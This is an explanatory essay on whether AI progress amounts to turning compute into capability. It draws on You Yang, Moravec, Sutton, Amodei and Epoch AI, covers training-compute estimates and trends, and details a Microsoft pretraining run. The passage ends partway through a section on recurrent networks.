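# Converting compute into intelligence: how far AI progress is a matter of getting more capability from each unit of computation

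## The claim, and the ideas needed to judge it

Chatbots, coding agents and other modern AI systems get their abilities from very large amounts of computation. During training, a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model does well on the examples it receives. Researchers call the arithmetic this requires "compute". Some of them describe AI development as the conversion of compute into intelligence, so that progress means using more compute and, above all, getting more capability from each unit of it. The idea goes back to the 1970s. It appeals to people partly because it seems to make AI progress measurable as the ratio of capability to compute.

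### Basic terms

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at around 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about three centuries at full speed, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

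Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text. The result is called the base model. Researchers grade it by its loss on text it has not seen. To calculate the loss, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this model has a perplexity of 4. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or performance from compute, model size and data.

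Developers then train the base model further. Fine-tuning continues training on smaller, chosen sets of examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts it according to a reward based on the result, such as whether its code passes tests. Some of the training text may be synthetic data, which is text that models have written, rewritten or filtered. One common use of synthetic data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

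Running a trained model takes inference compute, and a model that reasons at length before it answers takes a lot. *GATE* treats inference as a cost that recurs with every use and training as a fixed cost, because a developer can copy a trained model any number of times.

### You Yang's version of the claim

You Yang, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS), stated the claim most explicitly in a December 2025 essay, *The Bottleneck of Intelligent Growth*. He specializes in getting many chips to train one neural network together. His NUS profile, *Yang You*, credits his team with speed records in 2017 for training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and in 2019 for training the language model BERT.

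You's essay begins with the question of what intelligence is. According to Sharma's *Even $30 Billion Might Not 'Recreate GPT-4'?*, You offers practical criteria instead of a formal definition. He asks whether a person would follow an AI's advice in a critical life decision, and whether anyone would let it replace an expert when the stakes are high and the outcome is uncertain. He thinks such cases all depend on the ability to predict future states, which is why he sees next-token prediction as the engine of recent progress.

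He then treats pretraining, fine-tuning and RL as the same kind of process. In each, the computer calculates a gradient, the direction to adjust every parameter to improve the model, and updates the parameters. On this view, choosing among them means deciding where to spend compute. He believes pretraining is still the main source of a model's intelligence because it uses the most computation.

In his account, the past decade went well because graphics chips (GPUs) kept supplying more parallel arithmetic and the transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models, could use it. Next-token prediction gave those models a nearly endless supply of things to learn. You's worry is that this combination may stop making good use of additional compute. His test is whether raising a single training run from 10^n to 10^(n+3) FLOP, a thousandfold increase, still reliably produces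 a much stronger model. If that becomes doubtful, the bottleneck is the methods or the overhead of moving data between chips, rather than the supply of compute.

The test comes with a thought experiment in which Google gives a researcher $30 billion and six months. In You's view, the researcher should not necessarily pick Mamba, a rival of the transformer that processes more text per second, because higher throughput makes intelligence cheaper without making it smarter at the same cost. He would look instead at higher numerical precision, more elaborate optimizers (the procedures that turn gradients into parameter updates), more scalable architectures or loss functions, and more passes over the data. Several of these use more arithmetic per training example, whereas the usual aim is to use less. They are worthwhile only if capability rises by more than the extra compute would have raised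 it without them.

Two steps in the argument are weak. First, as Sharma remarks, nobody has settled whether planning, causal modelling and long-term consistency reduce to prediction. Second, and more seriously, inferring that pretraining contributes the most intelligence because it uses the most compute assumes that every stage converts compute equally well, which is the point in dispute. Evidence against that assumption appeared nearly a year before the essay, in January 2025, when Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that RL was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains. An extra million dollars of pretraining was not producing gains of that size.

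The thousandfold test is better but imprecise. It needs a definition of "much stronger" and a rule about whether the developer may improve the methods between the small run and the large one. If the methods also improved, a better model wouldn't show how much more compute the old methods could make good use of.

### Fifty years of the same argument

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) made the case for compute when researchers had very little of it. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second to an image of a million pixels. A PDP-10, a standard research computer of the time, took about 160 seconds to perform one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this gap by a factor of about ten because a programmable machine need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.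 He compared the problem to aviation, writing "With enough power anything will fly," and argued that the remaining shortage was distorting the whole field, with researchers working on clever shortcuts that might not exist.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, answered within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers, "well enough programmed", could reach it, although he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase. He also argued that if computers lacked only speed, they could do the same work given more time. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 needed 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, to process one picture fully, and a newer machine needed about nine hours,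 so it should already have been possible to demonstrate a brute-force vision program.

It was a good objection, but it considered only the compute needed to run a finished program. Moravec argued just as much that more compute would help researchers find the program, because they could build competing schemes and compare them by experiment.

Two decades later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) restated the argument as a historical pattern in which AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers' hardware does. He predicted that cheap machines would have the power to match the brain in the 2020s. His evidence included the poor results from about 1960 to 1990, when the machines available to a typical AI researcher stayed at around one million instructions per second because the number of researchers grew and funding kept each one's computer small.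 Results improved in the 1990s, along with the hardware. This fits the pattern, but in 1976 Moravec had explained the sparse results of an earlier period differently. He wrote that computers had been improving tenfold every five years then, but were still too far short of the power needed. Since the theory can explain poor results both when compute is growing and when it is flat, it can't be tested without a figure for how much compute is needed.

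*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the idea. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had built in human knowledge, which helped at first and then stalled, and a more general method that could use much more computation outperformed their systems. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems with hand-written knowledge of words and of the vocal tract. Sutton argued that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper while researchers plan as though the amount available were constant. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. His cases are successes chosen after the fact, and he does not measure how much the new method and the extra compute each contributed.

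Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, had written an internal note along the same lines in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued in it that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven factors. The first is raw compute, and the others are the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two matters of numerical stability. Most of these are conditions for turning compute into capability, so the hypothesis covers how compute is converted as well as how much is used.

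In the same interview, Patel raised an objection from Sutton, who is himself sceptical of large language models. Patel paraphrased it, with a caveat, as saying that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute. Amodei conceded that it is puzzling that models are trained on trillions of tokens when people never see trillions of words, but he guessed that it probably does not matter.

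In *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie, who evaluates AI systems, jokingly calls the idea the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it from Moravec through Sutton (Albanie, 2025). He had spent months at Oxford designing specialised computer vision networks when, in early 2021, a simple system with far more pretraining compute outperformed them. He says many senior engineers had a similar shock in 2025.

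### Effective compute

Moravec and Sutton wrote mainly about the amount of compute, while Amodei's 2025 essay introduced terms for how much capability each unit of compute yields. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Spending more moves a developer along this curve. A better method shifts the curve, so with a twofold "compute multiplier", reaching 40 percent costs $5 million. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, most small (about 1.2-fold) and a very few as large as tenfold. Companies then spend the savings on smarter models.

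The usual way to combine the two movements is an identity:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

Capability then rises with effective compute. The efficiency multiplier is the factor by which current methods reduce the compute needed to reach the same result, relative to the methods of a reference year. If current methods need one eighth as much compute, the multiplier is 8, and a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 8 × 10^26 effective FLOP, the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result.

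Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, give a formal version. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year in which a model appears and Y₀ the reference year. They assume that better methods make each parameter and each token worth more at a steady exponential rate:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

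Physical compute C is roughly 6 × N × D. Putting the effective quantities in place of the physical ones gives

effective compute = C × exp((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀))

The exponential term is the efficiency multiplier, which equals 1 in the reference year. Ho and colleagues estimated the two rates from the losses of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text datasets. In the formula, the multiplier depends only on the date, an assumption that will be important later.

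Money buys compute, which is then converted into capability. *GATE* uses H for the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware supplies and S for the number of effective FLOP per physical FLOP, so one effective FLOP per year costs 1/(H × S) dollars. Amodei's curve is in dollars, so it combines the effect of cheaper chips, which raise H, with that of better methods, which raise S.

Amodei's numbers also show why a conversion rate means little unless we know the level of capability it applies to. Going from 20 to 40 percent costs an extra $9 million, and going from 40 to 60 percent costs an extra $90 million, so each dollar buys a tenth as much on the second step even though the methods are no worse. You's test concerns this slope at the far end of the curve, while a multiplier concerns the curve's position. The multiplier could keep rising every year while the slope flattened, and if the slope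 became flat enough, further multipliers would be nearly worthless.

You's contrast between cheaper AI and smarter AI depends on the same point. On Amodei's curve, a saving can be turned into more capability, because a developer who can reach the old level for half the money can spend the other half on going further. The contrast holds only if the saving doesn't carry over to larger scale, or if more spending no longer improves capability.

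### Bookkeeping, history and advice

People who say that AI progress is a matter of converting compute into intelligence may be making any of several claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The claim can be read simply as a definition of effective compute as physical compute multiplied by efficiency. It is then true by definition, but it can still be a poor summary of AI progress. *GATE* relies on this definition but acknowledges that it reduces all algorithmic progress to a single dimension, leaves out the availability and quality of data, and ignores that an improvement may help more at one scale than at another.

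The historical version of the claim is that compute, efficiency, or both caused past progress. Moravec's 1998 regularity is an example. This version could be false, and researchers can estimate how much each factor contributed. Ho and colleagues found that for language models from 2012 to 2023, growth in physical compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did, although algorithms improved quickly.

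The claim can be read as advice to researchers about what to work on. Sutton urges them to stop building their own knowledge into systems and to prefer methods that keep improving with more computation. You's advice is to favour designs that can absorb a huge budget over designs that save money at today's scale. This advice does not follow from the history alone, because a field that puts most of its money into scaling will find that scaling explains most of its progress, and will learn little about the alternatives it didn't fund. The advice may still be right, and the record in chess, Go, speech and vision is at least some reason to take it.

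### The objection that the claim is empty

Suppose a new model is better than the last one but took no more compute to develop. By the definition above, the efficiency multiplier has gone up, whether the cause was a new architecture, cleaner text, a thousand hired experts or a bug fix. If "efficiency" means every improvement that compute does not explain, then saying that AI progress consists of compute and efficiency rules nothing out. Economists have long had the same problem with total factor productivity, the part of growth left over after counting labour and capital.

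*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) makes the complaint concrete by sorting the advances that people lump together. Some improve the core learning algorithm. Others make long inputs practical, fit the software to particular hardware, or improve the data. A last group, which includes the ability to handle images and the use of outside tools, has no natural measure in units of efficiency. One can invent a number for these by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to match them, but for some abilities no amount may have been enough.

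The same post shows how easily part of a company's growth can be counted twice, once under each factor. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 percent of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips but has trouble connecting them, so the figure drops to 40 percent until its engineers bring it back up to 60. Someone could count the new chips in full and also count the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. Counting the FLOP that the chips actually perform avoids this error, because the recovery then counts only as physical compute.

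Growth in scale can also look like an improvement in algorithms. Suppose the transformer beats the older LSTM network by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025, and nobody changes the algorithm in between. Measured against the LSTM, efficiency appears to have risen tenfold, although only the size of the models changed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gain it reconstructs, measured logarithmically, to changes whose benefit depends on scale. The two factors in the identity are therefore not independent, and an efficiency multiplier is meaningful only with a stated scale and point of reference.

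The claim can still be made testable by choosing a measure of capability in advance, counting compute separately from it, and making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Loss on a fixed body of text is the oldest and most stable measure of capability, but few people want a model for its ability to predict text. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. The evaluation group METR uses a time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before a model's chance of completing it falls below a stated level. Albanie gives 50 percent time horizons on a set of software tasks of about 5 minutes for the best model METR had measured in early 2024 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, with wide margins of error.

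You prefers to measure compute in FLOP rather than the usual token counts, parameter counts or response speeds. He argues that those also reflect commercial choices, and that FLOP is the hardest measure to make look better than it is.

You's thousandfold test counts as a prediction if the developer holds the methods fixed and says beforehand how much better the larger model should be. A multiplier also yields predictions. A method that saves half the compute at 10^22 FLOP should save a predictable share at 10^25, and a multiplier measured on loss should carry over, at least roughly, to useful tasks. Where such predictions keep failing, calling the gains "efficiency" does not explain them.

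Outsiders can run only some of these checks. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, a podcast episode of November 2026, economists and forecasters at the research organisation Forethought say that AI companies hold the data that would settle such questions. They also point out that the transformer and the mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, bring gains only at large scale. A university group that sees no gain from a new method on a small budget has therefore learned little about what the method would do in a frontier training run.

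## How much compute has gone into training over two decades

In September 2010, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a small language model that had taken about 5 × 10^16 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, or ten billion times as much. That is an average increase of a factor of 4.7 a year. Both figures are outside estimates, because many papers don't report training compute and the leading companies now rarely disclose it.

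### Estimating compute from outside

If the size of a model and of its training data are public, anyone can estimate how many operations its training took. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Calculating the gradient takes about 4 more, for a total of 6. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens, and double that if the model goes through the data twice. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, this gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula includes only the parameters that are active for each token.

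The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, the fraction of peak speed they reach. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, puts utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 percent, because memory and network connections slow the chips. Outsiders usually have to guess this fraction, so Epoch prefers to count operations when it can.

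The two methods can agree closely. *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI study by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, applied both to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics chips for five to six days, which comes to 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP at 33 percent utilisation. Counting the operations in 90 passes over 1.2 million images gives 4.7 × 10^17. The difference is well within the factor of two or three that Amodei and Hernandez were aiming for.

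Recent commercial models are harder, because the inputs are themselves guesses. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the model. It estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and a run of 90 to 165 days. With the middle of each range, a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40 percent, the calculation is:

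63,000 chips × 122 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

With the lowest inputs and 30 percent utilisation, the estimate is 0.9 × 10^26. With the highest inputs and 50 percent, it is 7 × 10^26, nearly eight times as much. Epoch AI's database lists about 4 × 10^26. An earlier Epoch list had 6.4 × 10^25, marked as low-precision, so the estimate for this model has risen by a factor of six.

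When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute similar models needed to score as well. These estimates are useless for measuring how much capability a unit of compute provides, because they already assume a relationship between compute and capability. Epoch says to exclude them from any study of compute and benchmarks.

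Epoch gives each entry a 90 percent interval, which extends by a factor of 3 either way for the best estimates, 10 for the next class and 31 for the most speculative. GPT-4 is in the most speculative class because the estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports about its hardware and the length of its training. Taken literally, its interval runs from 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth rates are much less uncertain than single entries. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute rose about 1,700-fold in five years, or 4.3-fold a year. If the figure for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of three either way, the rate would still be between 3.4-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

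### The first measurements of the trend

Amodei and Hernandez looked at 15 well-known systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that mastered Go through self-play. Training compute had doubled every 3.4 months and risen 300,000-fold. They attributed this mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI later added older systems, whose training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

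The fast trend stopped around the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a larger dataset, covering 123 milestone systems going back to 1952, and found slower and steadier growth. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every 6 months. The paper also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in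 late 2015. Their training compute started at 100 to 1,000 times that of the other models and doubled about every 10 months.

This result differs from OpenAI's because the two analyses cover different periods and group the models differently; the underlying estimates are nearly the same. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to the years between AlexNet and AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. The AlphaGo family used far more compute than anything before it and came near the end of the period, so a single line through all the points is very steep. This could mean either that a single trend slowed down after 2017 or that OpenAI had mixed two trends. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation, though without much confidence. They had picked out the large models by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold to match.

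In 2024 Epoch AI replaced this grouping with a simpler rule, counting a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest when it came out. The training compute of frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, or 3.3-fold including them. Epoch's tentative explanation is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so they could grow quickly until about 10^22 FLOP, beyond which developers had to build dedicated clusters.

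### Language models since 2020

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 4 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 × 10^25 |

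The figures for 2025 come from Epoch's database, which *Power & grid demand* reproduces. GPT-3 took about 75 times as much compute as GPT-2 and came a little over a year later, while GPT-4 took about 67 times as much as GPT-3 but came nearly three years later. The training compute of language models started far below that of the largest game-playing systems and grew very fast until it caught up around mid-2020. Since then it has grown at about the same rate as the frontier as a whole.

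Epoch tested that rate by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4-fold a year would give 1 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, and 5-fold would give 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two, and Gemini Ultra also falls between the corresponding projections. This is a fair test of the rate, but Epoch ran it in hindsight, and pre-2020 data alone would have suggested anything from 3-fold to 7-fold growth a year.

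Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 percent interval of 4- to 6-fold a year (*Trends in AI*, November 2026 edition). The trend line for the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold. This is more than the 1,700-fold increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4, probably because GPT-3 used far more compute than the other language models of early 2020.

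There is much less evidence about the most recent models. In September 2026 Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch, which has had little data on closed models since early 2025. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were pretrained with the compute of a 100,000-chip cluster, 10 to 25 times as much as the original GPT-4. That would be 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, plus a similar amount for RL.

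OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A fifth of them, running for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, would perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, so a training run of that size was possible in 2026. Informal outside estimates for the largest models of 2026 are also around 10^27 FLOP. If the 5-fold trend had continued, it would have reached that level in late 2025. Growth may therefore have slowed, but these estimates are too rough to establish it.

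### Where the growth came from

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the computing performance a dollar buys has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the observed rate, and spending accounts for about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that costs grew more slowly, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, after spreading the price of the chips over their useful life. On their figure, spending would explain about 60 percent of a 4.2-fold annual rise in compute. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

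Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute since 2018. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may have added another 1.1-fold a year, though only 22 models had usable figures. More chips and longer runs both cost money, and their combined growth of 2.6-fold a year is close to the growth in cost that Cottier and colleagues found.

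*Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* describes clusters of more than 100,000 chips that cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI reported that the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year. Training compute could grow faster than that because developers also spent longer training each model.

Part of the gain in chip speed comes from lower-precision arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, a chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second if each number has half as many bits. Before 2019 most developers trained with 32-bit numbers. They then moved to 16 bits, and recent chips run faster still at 8. Epoch counts every operation equally whatever its precision, and its breakdown does not separate this effect from other improvements in chips. If an 8-bit operation contributes less to training than a 32-bit one, Epoch's series overstates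 the growth in useful compute. You Yang proposes the opposite approach, using higher precision and fewer operations in the hope that each contributes more.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that on this pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. It probably used around 6 × 10^25, about a sixth of what GPT-4.5 used six months earlier, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

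Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then made extra post-training very productive. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given performance about tenfold. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million.

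Epoch argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more compute for each one, and good training tasks were scarce. Meanwhile, competitors were gaining, especially Anthropic in coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, although Epoch is unsure how much that mattered. Only the final training run used less compute, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still rising.

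Epoch expected the decline to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 has since come out, but the forecast can't be confirmed from Epoch's September 2026 summary, which still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, even though the largest runs grew 5-fold a year. GPT-5 was an extreme case of this. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than their competitors. The largest runs are therefore a poor guide to how much compute the best model used at any given time.

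### What the total means once RL is large

When pretraining took 99 percent of the compute, the total was a good measure of how much text a model of a given size had processed. In RL, the model has to generate its own attempts before it can learn from them, so much of the arithmetic goes into running the model instead of updating it. Chips also tend to run further below their peak speed when they generate text token by token, which makes estimates from chip-hours less reliable. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At the usual 30 to 50 percent of the 16-bit peak, that comes to between 2.7 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat less than the 5 × 10^26 in Epoch's database. Some use of 8-bit arithmetic could explain the difference. Both figures also depend largely on xAI's public statements, which are vague.

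This problem had already come up with AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its compute to simulate games for training data. In 2024 Epoch excluded it from its preferred trend as atypical. RL is now standard in training the largest models, so analysts can no longer exclude the models that use it as outliers. In 2025 Epoch cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at one percent of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and after that it could not grow faster than the total training budget for long.

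Two models with the same total compute may now have been trained very differently, with almost all of it going to pretraining in one and half going to RL in the other. The total also depends on what is counted. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a small one, Epoch asks whether the compute used to train the large model should count towards the small one's total. Counting it could make that total much larger.

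GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 with a sixth of the compute, so by the definition of effective compute, its efficiency multiplier was more than six times as high. Much of that gain came from a one-time shift of compute into a stage of training that developers had barely used.

### Training runs and the supply of chips

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the factor by which the compute used in single training runs grows each year. It grew about 6-fold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just set off a surge in demand for Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

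Sales measure new capacity, while training draws on all the chips already installed. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the installed total will eventually grow at the same rate. Its growth seems to be approaching that rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity at 2.6-fold a year in November 2026.

Single training runs have grown faster than the chip supply largely because they have become longer. The number of chips in a run multiplied by the speed of each chip grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2018, almost the same as the recent growth in chip sales, although the periods differ. A company can also use a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year through 2025, but it still had only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of the year.

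Neither can continue indefinitely, but a single training run still uses a very small part of the available compute. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 could supply 140 billion chip-hours in a year, and Grok 4's training took less than 0.2 percent of that. The length of runs is likely to become a limit much sooner than the supply of chips. If it keeps growing 1.53-fold a year, a run length of four months would grow to more than nine months within two years.

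## How pretraining turns compute into better prediction

Pretraining repeats one cycle hundreds of thousands of times. The chips run the model over a batch of text, measure its loss, calculate the gradient and update the parameters. A unit of compute achieves more when more of the chips' capacity goes into this cycle and when each repetition lowers the loss further.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report of June 2026, gives enough detail to follow a recent run through these steps. The base model is a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. Its main pretraining run covered 30 trillion tokens in batches of 134 million, which makes about 224,000 updates. Each update took

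6 × 35 billion parameters × 134 million tokens ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP

and the whole run took about 6.3 × 10^24.

### The factor of 6

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, got the 6 by counting the matrix multiplications in a transformer. Calculating the gradient accounts for 4 of the 6, twice as much as running the model forward, because it takes two calculations at every layer, each as large as the forward one. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, which is used to update them. The other finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to calculate the gradient for the layer below.

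The formula leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text. Attention is the mechanism that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Kaplan and colleagues, who trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, could ignore this part because it is small when the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. Microsoft's model has a width of 6,656 and trained on passages of 16,384 tokens, so it meets this condition by a smaller margin, but five out of six of its attention layers look back only 512 tokens, which avoids most of the extra computation.

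### What the hardware loses

At their rated speed, Microsoft's 8,192 GB200 chips could have finished the main run in under four days. Microsoft AI achieved about 20 percent utilisation, below the usual 30 to 50 percent, so the run would take about 18 days. The 20 percent figure is slightly too high, because Microsoft AI measures utilisation against the chips' 16-bit speed, but the chips did part of the work in 8 bits, which is faster.

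Much of the missing time is spent moving numbers. A chip can't multiply numbers until they arrive from memory, and some simple steps keep the memory busy while the arithmetic units sit idle. One routine that prepared tokens for the experts used only 10 percent of the available memory bandwidth until Microsoft's engineers rewrote it.

Chips also wait for each other, because each one processes its own share of the batch and they must all combine their gradients before every update. In a mixture of experts, each token must also go to whichever chips hold the experts it needs, and the results must come back. Microsoft AI kept this expert traffic within racks of 64 chips, where the connections are fastest, and used the slower network between racks for gradients and parameters. On an early version of the model, overlapping communication better with calculation made training about 1.1 times as fast.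 Together with three smaller changes, this raised utilisation from 18 to 22 percent.

A design that learns more from each operation may use the hardware less efficiently. When Microsoft AI moved to a larger number of smaller experts and doubled the number of chips from 4,096 to 8,192, utilisation fell from 22 to about 16 percent, because each matrix multiplication became smaller and the overhead of starting it mattered more. Further engineering raised utilisation to 20 percent. The company also compared its layout, in which every other layer has experts, with one that has them in every layer. In one version, the alternative was 3 percent more efficient per FLOP but 18 percent less efficient per hour of training, and Microsoft AI kept its own layout. Such losses in hardware efficiency lower the conversion rate measured per chip-hour or per dollar, but not per FLOP.

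Rounding can erase some of what a model learns. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that many developers use, adding a tenth of a percent to a parameter changes nothing, because the sum rounds back to the old value. Single updates are often that small. To avoid this, Microsoft AI kept the main copy of the parameters, the running sums and the optimizer's records in 32 bits, while using 8-bit numbers for many of the large multiplications and 16-bit numbers to calculate the parameters' gradients. You Yang's proposal to spend compute on higher precision therefore has less room to help, since developers already use higher precision where rounding does the most damage.

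### Why the transformer suits parallel chips

Spreading one run over thousands of chips works only if the calculation divides into parts that don't have to wait for each other. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which were standard in language modelling before the transformer, divide badly. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward:

summary after token t = f(summary after token t − 1, token t)

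The chips can't start on token 1,000 until they have finished token 999. They can process many passages at once, but they have to work through each one in thousands of small steps. Each step applies the network's parameters to only one token per passage, so the chips do little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory.

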